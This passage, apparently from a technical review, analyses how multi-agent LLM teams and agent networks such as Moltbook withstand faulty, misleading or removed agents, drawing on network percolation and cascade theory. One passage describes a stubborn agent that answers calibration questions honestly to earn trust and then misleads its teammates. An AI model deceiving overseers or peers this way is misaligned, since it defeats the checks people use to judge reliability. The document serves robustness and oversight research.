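Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' lead to a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer. In the debate system MAD, for example, two debaters answer and a judge decides, so the sound debater can still win. In both chains, a single agent writes the program. The comparison is therefore partly about redundancy, as the programming results with GPT-3.5 and corrupted messages show:

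| System | Layout | Faulty agent | Programs correct without a fault | With the fault | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT | Chain | Code engineer | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | Coder | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchy | Debater | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
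| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | Solver | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost exactly as many points as MetaGPT, a chain. Flat teams lost slightly more on average than chains, but this ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, which leaves just one chain and one flat team to compare on the other three tasks. Only MAD, which has two agents doing the same job, clearly stands out.

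If an operator removed the same workers, MAD would probably suffer the least damage again because it would still have a debater, but removing its judge would leave no agent to decide.

Faulty agents did more damage when they were higher in the team's hierarchy. In MetaGPT, 22.0% of programs were correct with a faulty product manager, compared with 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In AgentVerse, the faults were written into the agents' instructions, and the test had only 50 arithmetic questions. The team answered seven correctly (14%) when the solver and critic were both faulty, and one (2%) when the solver and planner were.

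A further test with four agents compared a star with a complete graph on the same questions. The star's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the type of fault, and the complete graph's fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. Huang and colleagues take this as support for having a leader, but the complete graph lost only one more question than the star with one type of fault and two more with the other.

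They also tried two remedies on the weaker layouts. One adds an instruction to every agent to challenge the work it receives, and the other adds an inspector that intercepts every message and corrects errors. These are the results for Self-collaboration:

| | No remedy | Agents challenge one another | Inspector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
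| Corrupted messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

When the instructions were faulty, the two remedies together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Neither would help much if the coder were missing, because there would be no program to correct. The inspector also creates a new weak point. If every message has to pass through it, losing it can cut off every agent at once.

### Teams of ten to twenty agents

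Zhou and colleagues measured the resilience score R in larger teams, in which every agent does the same job and runs on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents debate for three rounds, each reading only its neighbours' answers. As before, p is the chance that an agent gives a random answer in a given round.

On 30 random graphs, with questions about valid chess moves, R generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links. The researchers also trained a language model to design better layouts. Measuring R for a single ten-agent team on maths problems can take hours, so they first trained a small neural network to predict whether a team would answer a question correctly. The network was right 86% of the time, and they used its predictions as the reward for the language model's designs. A final stage rewrote each agent's instructions to suit its place in the layout.

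These are the R scores of the finished teams with 10 and 20 agents:

| Agents | Links | Maths | Exam questions | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.790 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.823 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.823 |

Doubling the number of agents while keeping the same number of links per agent raised R in eight of nine comparisons. Going from one link per agent to two raised it in five of six, but going from two to three never raised it. Some of these differences are tiny, but the results give no reason to use a complete graph.

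The scores also reflect the rewritten instructions, which in one example tell the agent to watch for misleading information from the agents it reads. On maths, with ten agents and ten links, another method that improved only the instructions and used a random graph scored 0.785, not far below 0.813.

In that same case, the generated layout gave every agent the same number of links. Zhou and colleagues criticise two rival designs for leaving agents unconnected, so their own layout is presumably connected. With ten agents and ten links, it must then be a ring. A ring has no hub, so a fault would not be especially damaging at any one position.

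Having agents answer at random is a poor way to predict the effects of removing them, because an agent that answers at random in one round may recover in the next, but a removed agent doesn't return. Instructions to distrust other agents also don't help when a teammate stops responding. Every agent in these teams votes, even one without links, so splitting the graph in two can't stop the work as it could in a team of specialists.

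*Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) also found a complete graph more vulnerable than the layouts its own method generated. When one randomly chosen non-critical agent gave wrong output on school maths problems, accuracy fell by over 2 points in the complete graph, but only from 94.1% to 93.8% in the generated layouts. The test never corrupted a critical agent, so it gives little evidence about the effect of losing or corrupting a hub.

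### Faults at the hub and at the edge

In 2024, Yu and colleagues varied the number and arrangement of faulty agents in *NetSafe*, an early study of how misinformation affects teams with different layouts. Later studies compare positions within a layout more directly.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a single false statement into teams and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. In a star built with LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when the error began at the hub and 9.7% when it began at a leaf. In a star built with CrewAI, another framework, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. An error at a leaf has to get past the hub before it can reach any other agent.

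Their model of the spread shows why extra links can be harmful. Suppose k of an agent's neighbours have adopted the error, and each independently has a probability β of passing it on in a given round. The chance that the agent adopts it is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for teams in which every agent can message every other. At that value, an agent with one misled neighbour has a 37% chance of adoption per round, rising to 75% with three and 90% with five.

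The estimate for chains was much higher, at 0.92, perhaps because an agent with only one source can't check it against another. So a dense layout gives an error more routes to spread, but each may be less effective. In the fitted models, the error eventually reached 92% of agents in the chain, 98% in the dense layout, and 100% in the star.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in teams of six agents, one of which insisted on a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. For questions that the team answered correctly without this agent, the study measured the proportion of the other agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Averaged over six models and two sets of questions, this proportion was 0.65 when the stubborn agent was the hub of a star, 0.24 when it was a leaf, and 0.33 in a complete graph.

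They explain the order with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. Each agent's opinion is a weighted mix of its initial view, its current view, and its neighbours' views. Let N be the number of agents, ψ the pull of a sound agent's neighbours relative to its own initial view, and w the share of its attention to neighbours that goes to the stubborn agent. The stubborn agent's share of the team's average final opinion is

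hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N

complete graph: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / {N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]}

leaf: 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / {N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]}

The formula for the hub doesn't contain w, because the leaves have no other neighbour to listen to. With ψ = 0.5 and attention divided equally among neighbours, the shares are:

| Position of the stubborn agent | 6 agents | 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.53 |
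| Complete graph | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.07 |

As a team grows, a stubborn agent loses influence if it is a leaf or a member of a complete graph, but loses little if it is a hub. Experiments with four to eight agents fit this pattern. Larger teams were generally harder to mislead, but the hub kept much of its advantage.

These results can be reconciled with those of Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchies held up best, because the faulty agents in their main comparison were workers. Abedini and colleagues also found that a star resists a faulty leaf better than a complete graph does. If the stubborn agent is equally likely to be any of the six, the star's average is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24) / 6 = 0.31, almost the same as the complete graph's 0.33. The star is much worse only when the fault is at the hub, whether by chance or because an attacker chose it.

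The hub is also the costliest agent to remove. An operator who finds a fault there can leave it running and let it mislead every leaf, or shut it down and leave the leaves unable to reach one another. A complete graph makes the shutdown easy, but by then the faulty agent has had a direct link to everyone. The extra links that keep a team together after a removal also carry errors before it. (Whether isolating the agent still helps at that point depends largely on how quickly the operator acts.)

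A team can also keep its links and reduce the influence of unreliable agents. Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on ten questions with known answers and showed the scores to its teammates. With GPT-5 mini, the scores cut the stubborn agent's success rate from 0.19 to 0.02. But when the agent answered those ten questions honestly and misled its teammates afterwards, its success rate rose to 0.83, because they trusted it. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions lowered the rate to 0.35, which was still worse than having no scores.

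### Backup orchestrators

An obvious fix for the star's weakness is to add a second orchestrator that takes over if the first fails. In a team with one orchestrator and five workers, adding a standby linked to all six raises the number of links from 5 to 11. If the team then loses any one of its seven agents, the other six stay connected.

*MA-Mesh* (2026) describes automatic replacement of this kind for agents in any role. A language model sets the conditions for replacement in advance, and a "meta-agent" replaces any agent that meets them. The meta-agent is another component that has to keep running.

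To take over halfway through a task, a standby needs more than links. It also needs a record of which jobs the orchestrator has handed out and which results have come back. If it reads every message as it arrives, the team's orchestrator input roughly doubles, even when nothing fails. If it reads a log only after a failure, it adds little overhead until then, but the workers may have to wait while it catches up, and the log has to survive whatever stopped the orchestrator.

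The standby could perhaps run on a cheaper model, since changing only the orchestrator's model made little difference in Lu and colleagues' tests. A model from a different provider would also keep working during an outage that stopped the original.

The team also needs a rule for when the standby should take over. If it waits too long, work stops. If it takes over too soon, an orchestrator that was merely slow may still be handing out tasks, and two workers may make the same payment. One safeguard is to cancel the old orchestrator's credentials before the standby starts.

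A standby that takes over only when the orchestrator stops responding does not protect against an orchestrator that is running but wrong. The standby may also inherit the mistake when it copies the orchestrator's records. To outvote one faulty orchestrator, a team needs three that work separately and a program to compare their decisions, which roughly triples the computation for every decision.

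## In a large network, does it matter which agents are removed?

An operator can check every possible removal by hand in a network of six agents, but a network of thousands has too many combinations. How the links are distributed among the agents still gives a good idea of what a removal will do. If a few hubs hold many of the links, the network can lose most of its agents at random and still have a giant component, a connected group containing a sizable share of the remaining agents. The same network can break into small disconnected groups if it loses the hubs. The evidence comes from mathematics, simulations and calculations on recorded networks, not from shutting down real agents.

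### Random and targeted removal

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was a random graph, with links between randomly chosen pairs of nodes, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. In the other, nodes joined one at a time and tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced hubs. The researchers then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected.

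In the network with hubs, deleting 5% of nodes at random left the average shortest path between nodes unchanged, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. Deleting about 18% of nodes, starting with the best-connected, broke the network into many small pieces. Random deletion did little damage because it mostly removed nodes with only a few links, which made up most of the network.

A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes showed the same pattern. Randomly deleting 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average path length, but deleting the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

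Barabási's textbook *Network Science* estimates how many nodes ten real networks can lose before the giant component disappears. These are six of them:

| Network | Random removal | Best-connected nodes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Protein interactions | 88% | 6% |
| Internet | 92% | 16% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Film actors | 98% | 55% |
| Citations | 96% | 76% |

Hubs don't always make a network fragile. The actor and citation networks have so many links per node that more than half of their nodes must be removed before the network breaks apart, even when the best connected go first. The threshold also depends on how detailed the map is. The Internet's 16% is for a map of individual routers, whereas Albert and colleagues found a threshold of about 3% using a coarser map of links between whole networks.

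### Calculating the threshold

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out the threshold for random removal. Let k be an agent's degree, ⟨k⟩ the average degree, and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. Then

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

and the giant component disappears when the share of agents removed reaches

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The quantity κ is the average degree of an agent found by following a randomly chosen link. It is higher than ⟨k⟩ because an agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a link as an agent with two. One of the agent's links is the one just followed, so an average of κ − 1 lead onward. If a share f of agents is removed at random, an average of (κ − 1)(1 − f) of these links lead to surviving agents. If this average is above 1, each step reaches more agents than the last, and the connected group can grow to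 a sizeable share of the network. If it is below 1, the group soon stops growing. Setting the average equal to 1 gives the formula.

Suppose that 90% of the agents in a large network have 2 links and the other 10% are hubs with 22, and that the links are otherwise random. Then

⟨k⟩ = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4

⟨k²⟩ = 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 22² = 52

κ = 52 / 4 = 13

f = 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92

An operator would have to remove about 92% of the agents at random to destroy the giant component. In a random graph with the same average degree, κ is ⟨k⟩ + 1 = 5, so the threshold is only 75%.

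Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of about 28% for their random graph, which conflicts with the formula's 75%. The formula is probably the better guide, because in a simulation in *Network Science*, a random graph with an average degree of 2 broke up at about 50%, matching the formula.

Real networks are not wired at random, so the formula is only approximate for them. For the router map of the Internet, κ is 37.9 and the formula gives 97%, compared with the 92% in the table.

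In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues analyzed targeted removal by counting link-ends, of which every link has two, one at each agent. In the example, the hubs are 10% of the agents but hold 2.2 / 4 = 55% of the link-ends. After the hubs are removed, each of a survivor's original links leads to another survivor with probability 0.45. A survivor reached this way had only one other link, so the average number of ways onward is also 0.45, which is too low for a giant component. Only isolated agents and short lines of agents remain. On average, a survivor's group has 2.6 members, including the survivor.

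Removing only some of the hubs can do surprisingly little. Suppose the operator removes half of them, or 5% of all agents, and let u be the probability that a given link does not lead to the giant component. Then

u = 0.275 + 0.45u + 0.275u²¹

The link leads to a removed hub with probability 0.275. With probability 0.45 it leads to an ordinary agent, whose one other link must also fail to reach the giant component. With probability 0.275 it leads to a surviving hub, whose 21 other links must all fail. Solving for u, the probability that a link fails, gives u ≈ 0.5. An ordinary agent is cut off if both of its links fail, which happens a quarter of the time. The giant component therefore contains three-quarters of the ordinary agents and nearly all the surviving hubs, together 72.5% of the original network.

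The same calculation for other levels of removal gives these sizes, again as a share of the original network:

| Agents removed | At random | Hubs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 72.5% |
| 9% | 89.1% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 87.7% | 0% |

Removing about 95% of the hubs, or 9.5% of all agents, destroys the giant component. An operator who saw little damage after removing the first few hubs could badly underestimate the effect of removing the rest. The order of removal also matters in the random graph, but less. Removing its best-connected agents first destroys the giant component once about 36% of agents are gone, roughly half the share required when agents are removed at random.

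Communication deteriorates before the network breaks up. Cohen and colleagues argue that the average distance between two members of a giant component normally grows with the logarithm of the component's size, but near the threshold it grows with the square root of that size. Messages between agents would then pass through many more intermediaries, each of which can delay or distort them.

In many large networks, the share of nodes with k links falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 3 or less, κ grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold for random removal approaches 100%. Removing the best-connected nodes first still breaks up the network, because they hold a large share of the links. At α = 2.5, the best-connected 1% of nodes hold about 22% of the link-ends.

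### Small networks have no sharp threshold

Most of the teams in experiments so far had fewer than 20 agents, and this theory is a poor guide at that size. Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of 'small' networks*, simulated random graphs of 20 nodes with a 10% chance of a link between any two. According to the theory for large networks, the largest connected group should shrink to nothing once random removal has left ten nodes. In the simulations, its share of the surviving nodes declined gradually and then rose again, because the last remaining node counts as 100% of the survivors. Removing the best-connected nodes first sped up the decline, but still caused no sudden drop.

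Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues also derived a method that calculates the average size of the largest group for small random graphs. Its results matched the simulations closely for random removal and less closely for targeted removal. An operator who has the graph of a particular team can check each removal directly instead of relying on an average. For a team of 20, a program can check all 20 single removals and all 190 pairs almost instantly.

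### The Moltbook study

Moltbook, launched on 28 January 2026, is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post and comment. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, collected data on 39,924 agents, 235,572 posts and 1,540,238 comments. They drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post. An agent's in-degree is therefore the number of different agents that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of different agents whose posts it commented on.

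Activity was very unequal. Half of the agents wrote at most one comment, while a single agent wrote 120,969, nearly 8% of the total. The median in-degree was 6 and the highest was 1,031.

The network also had a small, dense core. The researchers found it by repeatedly removing agents with fewer than k links until the remaining agents all had at least k links to each other. The highest k that left any agents was 102, and it left 343, or 0.9% of the network.

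Sodano and colleagues then deleted agents from the recorded graph, either at random or in order of in-degree or out-degree. The table shows the size of the giant component as a share of the original network:

| Order of removal | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 99% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
| Highest in-degree first | 98% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
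| Highest out-degree first | 75% | 59% | 45% | 15% |

After the removal of 20% of agents, the giant component can't be larger than 80% of the original network. The 78% under random removal therefore means that about 97.5% of the survivors stayed connected. When the agents with the highest out-degree went first, only 19% did. (The random figure for 10% is probably a little too low. It implies that 96% of survivors stayed connected, which is fewer than after the removal of twice as many agents.)

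Removing the 1% of agents with the highest out-degree, about 400 agents, cut off a further 24% of the network, or roughly 24 agents for each one removed. Removing the same number of agents with the highest in-degree cut off only about 1%.

A likely reason is that at least a quarter of the agents never commented. These agents are linked to others only through the comments they receive, so removing a few prolific commenters isolates any agent that received comments only from them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It found that Moltbook's well-connected agents interact mainly with poorly connected ones, many of which therefore depend on these hubs.

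### What the Moltbook figures leave out

The study deleted entries from a record of past comments. No agent left Moltbook, so the figures don't show how the other agents would have responded.

The links in the record also represent past interactions rather than fixed channels. Removing the only agent between two others stops their messages in a team with fixed links, but on a public forum, two agents that have never interacted can presumably still read and answer each other's posts. The table shows how far past interaction depended on certain agents, but not whether the survivors could communicate.

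The researchers also ignored the direction of the links when they measured the damage. When they took direction into account, before removing any agents, the largest group whose members could all reach one another had only 13,369 agents, or 33.5% of the network. Treating links as two-way makes sense if agents read the comments on their own posts, but the comment record doesn't show whether they do.

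Connectivity also doesn't show how much useful exchange the network would lose. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a larger Moltbook dataset covering January to March 2026, in which 93.5% of posts received no replies. In the typical discussion it describes, agents comment on a hub's post but not on one another's comments. Removing the hub disconnects all the other agents, although they had hardly been talking to one another. An account that leaves the same advertisement under thousands of posts is also a large hub by out-degree, but removing it might improve the forum.

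Lu, Meng and colleagues scored how evenly the members of each discussion took part in the wider network, where 1 means all were equally active. The average was 0.41 on Moltbook and 0.69 for face-to-face contact at a conference. They note that the difference could be due to the forum's design, such as how it ranks threads, rather than to the agents.

The calculations also leave out the extra work that falls on other agents after a hub is lost, which could overload them.

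### Agents that form new links

All the thresholds above assume that survivors keep their remaining links and form no new ones. In the example with hubs, removing every hub left each survivor in a group of 2.6 agents on average. If random pairs of survivors then form new links, a giant component returns at only about 19 new links per 100 survivors. At that point, the new links connect each group to one further group on average.

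In *A Reliable Self-Organized Distributed Complex Network for Communication of Smart Agents*, Bakhshipoor, Azizi and Nedaaee Oskoee (2025) simulated 100 agents that repair their network. The agents were moving radio devices running small neural networks, not language models. Two devices could communicate when they were close enough. Each adjusted its transmission range based on its current range, its number of links and the density of devices around it. A device with too few links could also signal others to extend their range.

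Every 200 steps, the researchers removed ten devices at random. The network returned to full or nearly full connectivity within a few steps each time, even after half of the devices had been removed. The remaining devices had to transmit farther, which used more energy.

Bakhshipoor and colleagues also claim that the network withstands the targeted removal of well-connected devices. They base this on the network's even distribution of links and did not report testing the claim.

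Whether language-model agents could do the same depends largely on their permissions. On an open forum, an agent that has lost its usual contacts can comment on another post, but in a team with fixed links, it can't reach a new teammate unless the designers or the orchestrator allow it. If survivors tend to choose well-connected agents as their new contacts, as in Albert and colleagues' simulated network, they will create new hubs, and the network will again be vulnerable to the loss of its hubs. An operator trying to break up a harmful group would want to prevent any new links from forming.

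### Choosing agents by position or behaviour

Degree is easy to count, but it can miss an agent that connects two otherwise separate groups. Betweenness measures this by counting how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between others:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

The sum is over all pairs of agents s and t other than v. Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v.

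Suppose two teams of five agents, in which every agent can message all its teammates, are connected by a coordinator linked to two agents in each team. Those four contacts have the highest degree, with five links each, but removing any one of them leaves the other ten agents connected. Removing the coordinator, which has only four links, separates the teams because all 25 cross-team pairs communicate through it. Its betweenness is 25, compared with 9 for each contact and 0 for the other six agents.

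*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) calculated betweenness for agents on Moltbook to find those that connect weakly linked parts of the network. This takes much more computation than counting links because betweenness depends on the shortest routes between all pairs of agents. A network the size of the one Sodano and colleagues studied has nearly 800 million pairs. Each removal also changes the shortest routes, so the betweenness values have to be recalculated.

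Position matters most to someone who wants to break a network up, or to protect it. An operator who wants to stop harm will usually choose agents by their behaviour. Lu, Meng and colleagues calculated what would happen if Moltbook lost all its suspected "puppets", meaning accounts that appear to be under coordinated control. They flagged an account if it showed at least one of four signs:

- more than 847 posts in three months;
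- three or more posts in a row less than a second apart;
- near-duplicate text;
- posting in the same thread as more than ten other accounts within about five seconds.

These rules flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, or 66.1%. Most of those accounts posted rapidly, which is weak evidence of manipulation on a site built for automated agents. The researchers checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% to be puppets. If that rate holds for all flagged accounts, removing them would wrongly remove about 6,900.

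According to the paper's main results, deleting the flagged accounts reduced the average number of participants in a discussion from 9.93 to 5.54. But its methods section gives an average of 5.21 before any removal, so the size of the effect is unclear. The two sections also give different figures for inequality in the number of discussions each agent joined, where 0 means that all agents joined the same number. Inequality fell from 0.863 to 0.781 in one section and from 0.926 to 0.855 in the other. In both, activity remained very unequal after the removal, so the flagged accounts were not the only cause of the hubs.

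Lu, Meng and colleagues say that their data fit two explanations. The puppets may have damaged discussions that would otherwise have been more cohesive, or they may have been the main source of discussions with several participants. Removing them might help in the first case, once the other agents had time to adapt, but in the second the forum would mostly go quiet. Deleting accounts from a record can't show which explanation is right, because the recorded discussions took place with the puppets present.

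### When the graph is unknown

An operator may be able to contact individual agents without having a map of the whole network, for example when several organisations run the agents. Picking agents at random will mostly find poorly connected ones. A better way to find well-connected agents is to pick an agent at random and then pick one of its neighbours at random. This is usually called acquaintance immunisation, because it was first designed for choosing people to vaccinate.

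It works because well-connected agents have more neighbours who might lead to them. In a randomly wired network, the chance that a link leads to an agent of degree k is

k × P(k) / ⟨k⟩

where P(k) is the share of agents with that degree. In the earlier example, a randomly chosen agent is a hub 10% of the time, but a random neighbour is a hub 22 × 0.1 / 4 = 55% of the time.

Suppose the operator asks randomly chosen agents to name a random neighbour, and removes every agent named. The giant component disappears after about 57 requests per 100 agents. By then the operator has removed about 95% of the hubs and 24% of the ordinary agents, or 31% of the network. Random removal would require removing 92% of the network, and working from a full list of hubs would require removing 9.5%. Removing only agents that two others have named would spare more of the ordinary ones but take more requests.

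The method gains little in a network without hubs. In the random graph with an average degree of 4, a random neighbour has only 5 links on average. The method also relies on honest answers, and a faulty agent could name a harmless neighbour to protect another. Message logs are a safer source if the operator has access to them.

When links are one-way, the operator also has to decide which kind of neighbour to pick. On Moltbook, picking an agent whose post the first agent commented on favours agents with a high in-degree. Picking one that commented on the first agent's posts favours agents with a high out-degree, and removing those agents did much more damage in Sodano and colleagues' calculations.

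## When does one removal bring down other agents?

Removing one agent can cause others to fail through overload or dependence. In an overload, the survivors take on the missing agent's work and can't keep up. In a dependence failure, the survivors have time to work but are waiting for output that never arrives. Either can start a cascade, in which one agent's failure causes others to fail.

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another, because they share a model, provider or tool. Such a common-cause failure can look like a cascade, but cutting the links between agents doesn't stop it. Most of the theory comes from models of power grids and computer networks, so how it applies to language-model agents is largely inferred.

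### How much spare capacity a team needs

Suppose n agents share a stream of tasks equally. Each has a load L and can handle at most (1 + α)L, where α is its spare capacity. If the operator removes one agent and the others split its work, each survivor's load becomes

nL / (n − 1)

The survivors cope if this is no more than (1 + α)L, which simplifies to

α ≥ 1/(n − 1)

Ten agents with 10% spare capacity don't meet this condition. After one is removed, each of the nine survivors would carry about 111% of its old load but can handle only 110%, so all nine fail at once. With eleven agents, the ten survivors carry exactly 110%, which they can handle. A team of two needs 100% spare capacity to survive the loss of one. If the operator removes m agents together, the condition becomes α ≥ m/(n − m), so a team of eleven needs about 22% to survive the loss of two.

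The average spare capacity can be misleading when agents have different capacities. Suppose ten agents each carry a load of 100, and the operator removes one. Of the nine survivors, three have capacities of 110, 120 and 130, and six have a capacity of 150. Their average spare capacity is 40%, far more than the 11% in the formula. But the load rises to 111 each, and the weakest agent fails. The remaining eight then carry 125 each, so the next one fails. The load rises to 143, and the third fails, then to 167, and the other six fail. If the weakest agent had a capacity of 112, the cascade would not have started.

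In these examples, an overloaded agent stops working, but a language-model agent is more likely to fall behind. Suppose each of ten agents received 100 tasks an hour and could finish 110. After one removal, the other nine can finish 990 of the 1,000 tasks that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by only ten tasks an hour. An orchestrator that turned away 1% of the tasks could keep all nine agents working normally.

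### Overload in a network

When agents pass on one another's messages, a removal can overload some survivors much more than others. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled this with a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route. A node's initial load L is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α)L. After a removal, traffic takes the shortest remaining routes, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails. These two steps repeat until no node is overloaded.

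In a ring of six agents, for example, each agent has a load of 2, counting only the traffic it passes on for others. Removing any one agent leaves the other five connected in a chain, but the middle agent's load rises to 4 and the load on each of its two neighbours rises to 3. With 20% spare capacity, each agent can handle only 2.4, so all three fail, and the two agents at the ends can no longer reach each other.

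Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes. In a network with hubs and 20% spare capacity, removing one of the nodes that carried the most traffic overloaded or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected group shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carried little traffic. A network in which every node had three links had no cascades, even with only 5% spare capacity.

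A node's number of links is not always a good guide to its load. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, removing a single high-load node cut the largest connected group to less than half its size, even with 100% spare capacity. Removing one of the best-connected nodes didn't set off a large cascade. An operator with access to message logs should check how much traffic passes through an agent as well as how many links it has.

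The damage can also appear far from the removal. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a similar model on the British power grid and found that the failure of one line could overload distant ones. Checking only the removed agent's neighbours could therefore miss the start of a cascade. Earlier losses can also make a network more vulnerable to the next one. In the simulations of *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018), a network could keep most of its nodes after a large initial loss, yet be so close to its limit that one further failure destroyed it.

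### Removing more agents to save the rest

Removing additional nodes can limit an overload. Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, simulated 5,000-node networks with hubs, in which each node could handle 1.5 times its normal load. Removing the five busiest nodes set off a cascade that left only about 6% of the network connected. When Motter also removed a suitable number of lightly loaded nodes before the cascade began, about 60% stayed connected, even with the deliberate removals counted as losses.

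Removing nodes at the edge of the network can limit a cascade because these nodes carry little traffic for others, while their own messages travel a long way and add to the load on the nodes in between. Removing too few of them doesn't stop the cascade, and removing too many does more damage than the cascade would have. Cutting the links whose traffic had risen most also helped, leaving about six times as much of the network connected as doing nothing did.

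In the ring example, suppose the operator pauses one of the end agents immediately after the first removal leaves a chain of five. The remaining four form a chain in which the two middle agents each have a load of 2, within their capacity of 2.4, so all four stay connected. Without the pause, only two isolated agents would remain. Quarantine works well here because the operator can reconnect the paused agent later.

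The same tactic would backfire in a team that divides up tasks arriving from outside. Pausing another worker there reduces the team's capacity but not its work, so the load on the others rises further. The operator would need to drop some of the tasks or pause agents that create work, such as one that keeps sending low-priority requests.

### Dependence within and between networks

Agents with plenty of capacity can still fail if they need input from agents that have stopped. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, models this by having a node fail once a share φ of its neighbours has failed. One failed neighbour brings down a node with k links if φ ≤ 1/k. With φ = 0.3, an agent with three links fails after losing one neighbour, but an agent with four links fails only after losing two. A cascade can spread widely if enough of the agents that fail after one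 loss are linked to one another. In a random graph, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), this requires φ to be below about 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. There must also be enough links for failures to travel along. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) explains that large cascades occur between these two limits, so adding links can first make them possible and then prevent them.

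For AI agents, φ would represent how much missing input an agent can tolerate. A coder that needs all its inputs has a φ close to 0, while a vote-counting program that needs a majority has a φ of about 0.5. The model treats all neighbours as equally important, which is doubtful for a team of specialists.

Two networks can also depend on each other, as when power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, paired each node in one network with a node in another, so that if either fails, the other does too. A node also fails if it loses contact with the giant component of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network therefore makes their partners in the second fail, which disconnects more nodes there. The partners of those nodes in the first network then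 fail, and so on. A single random graph with an average degree of 4 keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes have been removed at random. For two such interdependent graphs, the limit is 1 − 2.4554/4, or about 39%. The collapse is also sudden, with the largest working group still containing 31% of the nodes just before the limit. Hubs make such a pair more vulnerable to random removal, because a hub fails when its partner does, even if the partner has few links.

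A team of agents and its tools would form such a pair if the agents also kept the tools running, for example by repairing the servers that carry their messages. More often the dependence runs one way. A failure at the model provider stops the agents, but losing one team of agents doesn't cause further failures at the provider. Connections between networks can even help if they let one network take over part of another's load. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* describes models of linked power grids in which an intermediate amount of coupling limits cascades best.

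### Hubs as barriers to a cascade

In Watts's model, hubs can stop a cascade because one failed neighbour is only a small share of a hub's links. Removing hubs can therefore weaken a network by taking away this protection as well as their links. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, tested this on simulated networks of 2,000 nodes with hubs and an average of about four links per node. Cachero removed the best-connected 10% of nodes and then made one randomly chosen remaining node fail.

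With φ = 0.22, the average cascade grew from 0.9% of nodes before the hubs were removed to 23.1% afterwards. Before the removal, none of the 1,000 trials produced a cascade of more than 10% of nodes. Afterwards, 377 of 1,000 did, while most of the others stayed below 1%.

At this threshold, a node with five links survives the failure of one neighbour (20% of its links), but a node with four links fails (25%). Removing the hubs takes away nodes that would have blocked the cascade. It also removes links from the remaining nodes, so some that had five links now have four or fewer.

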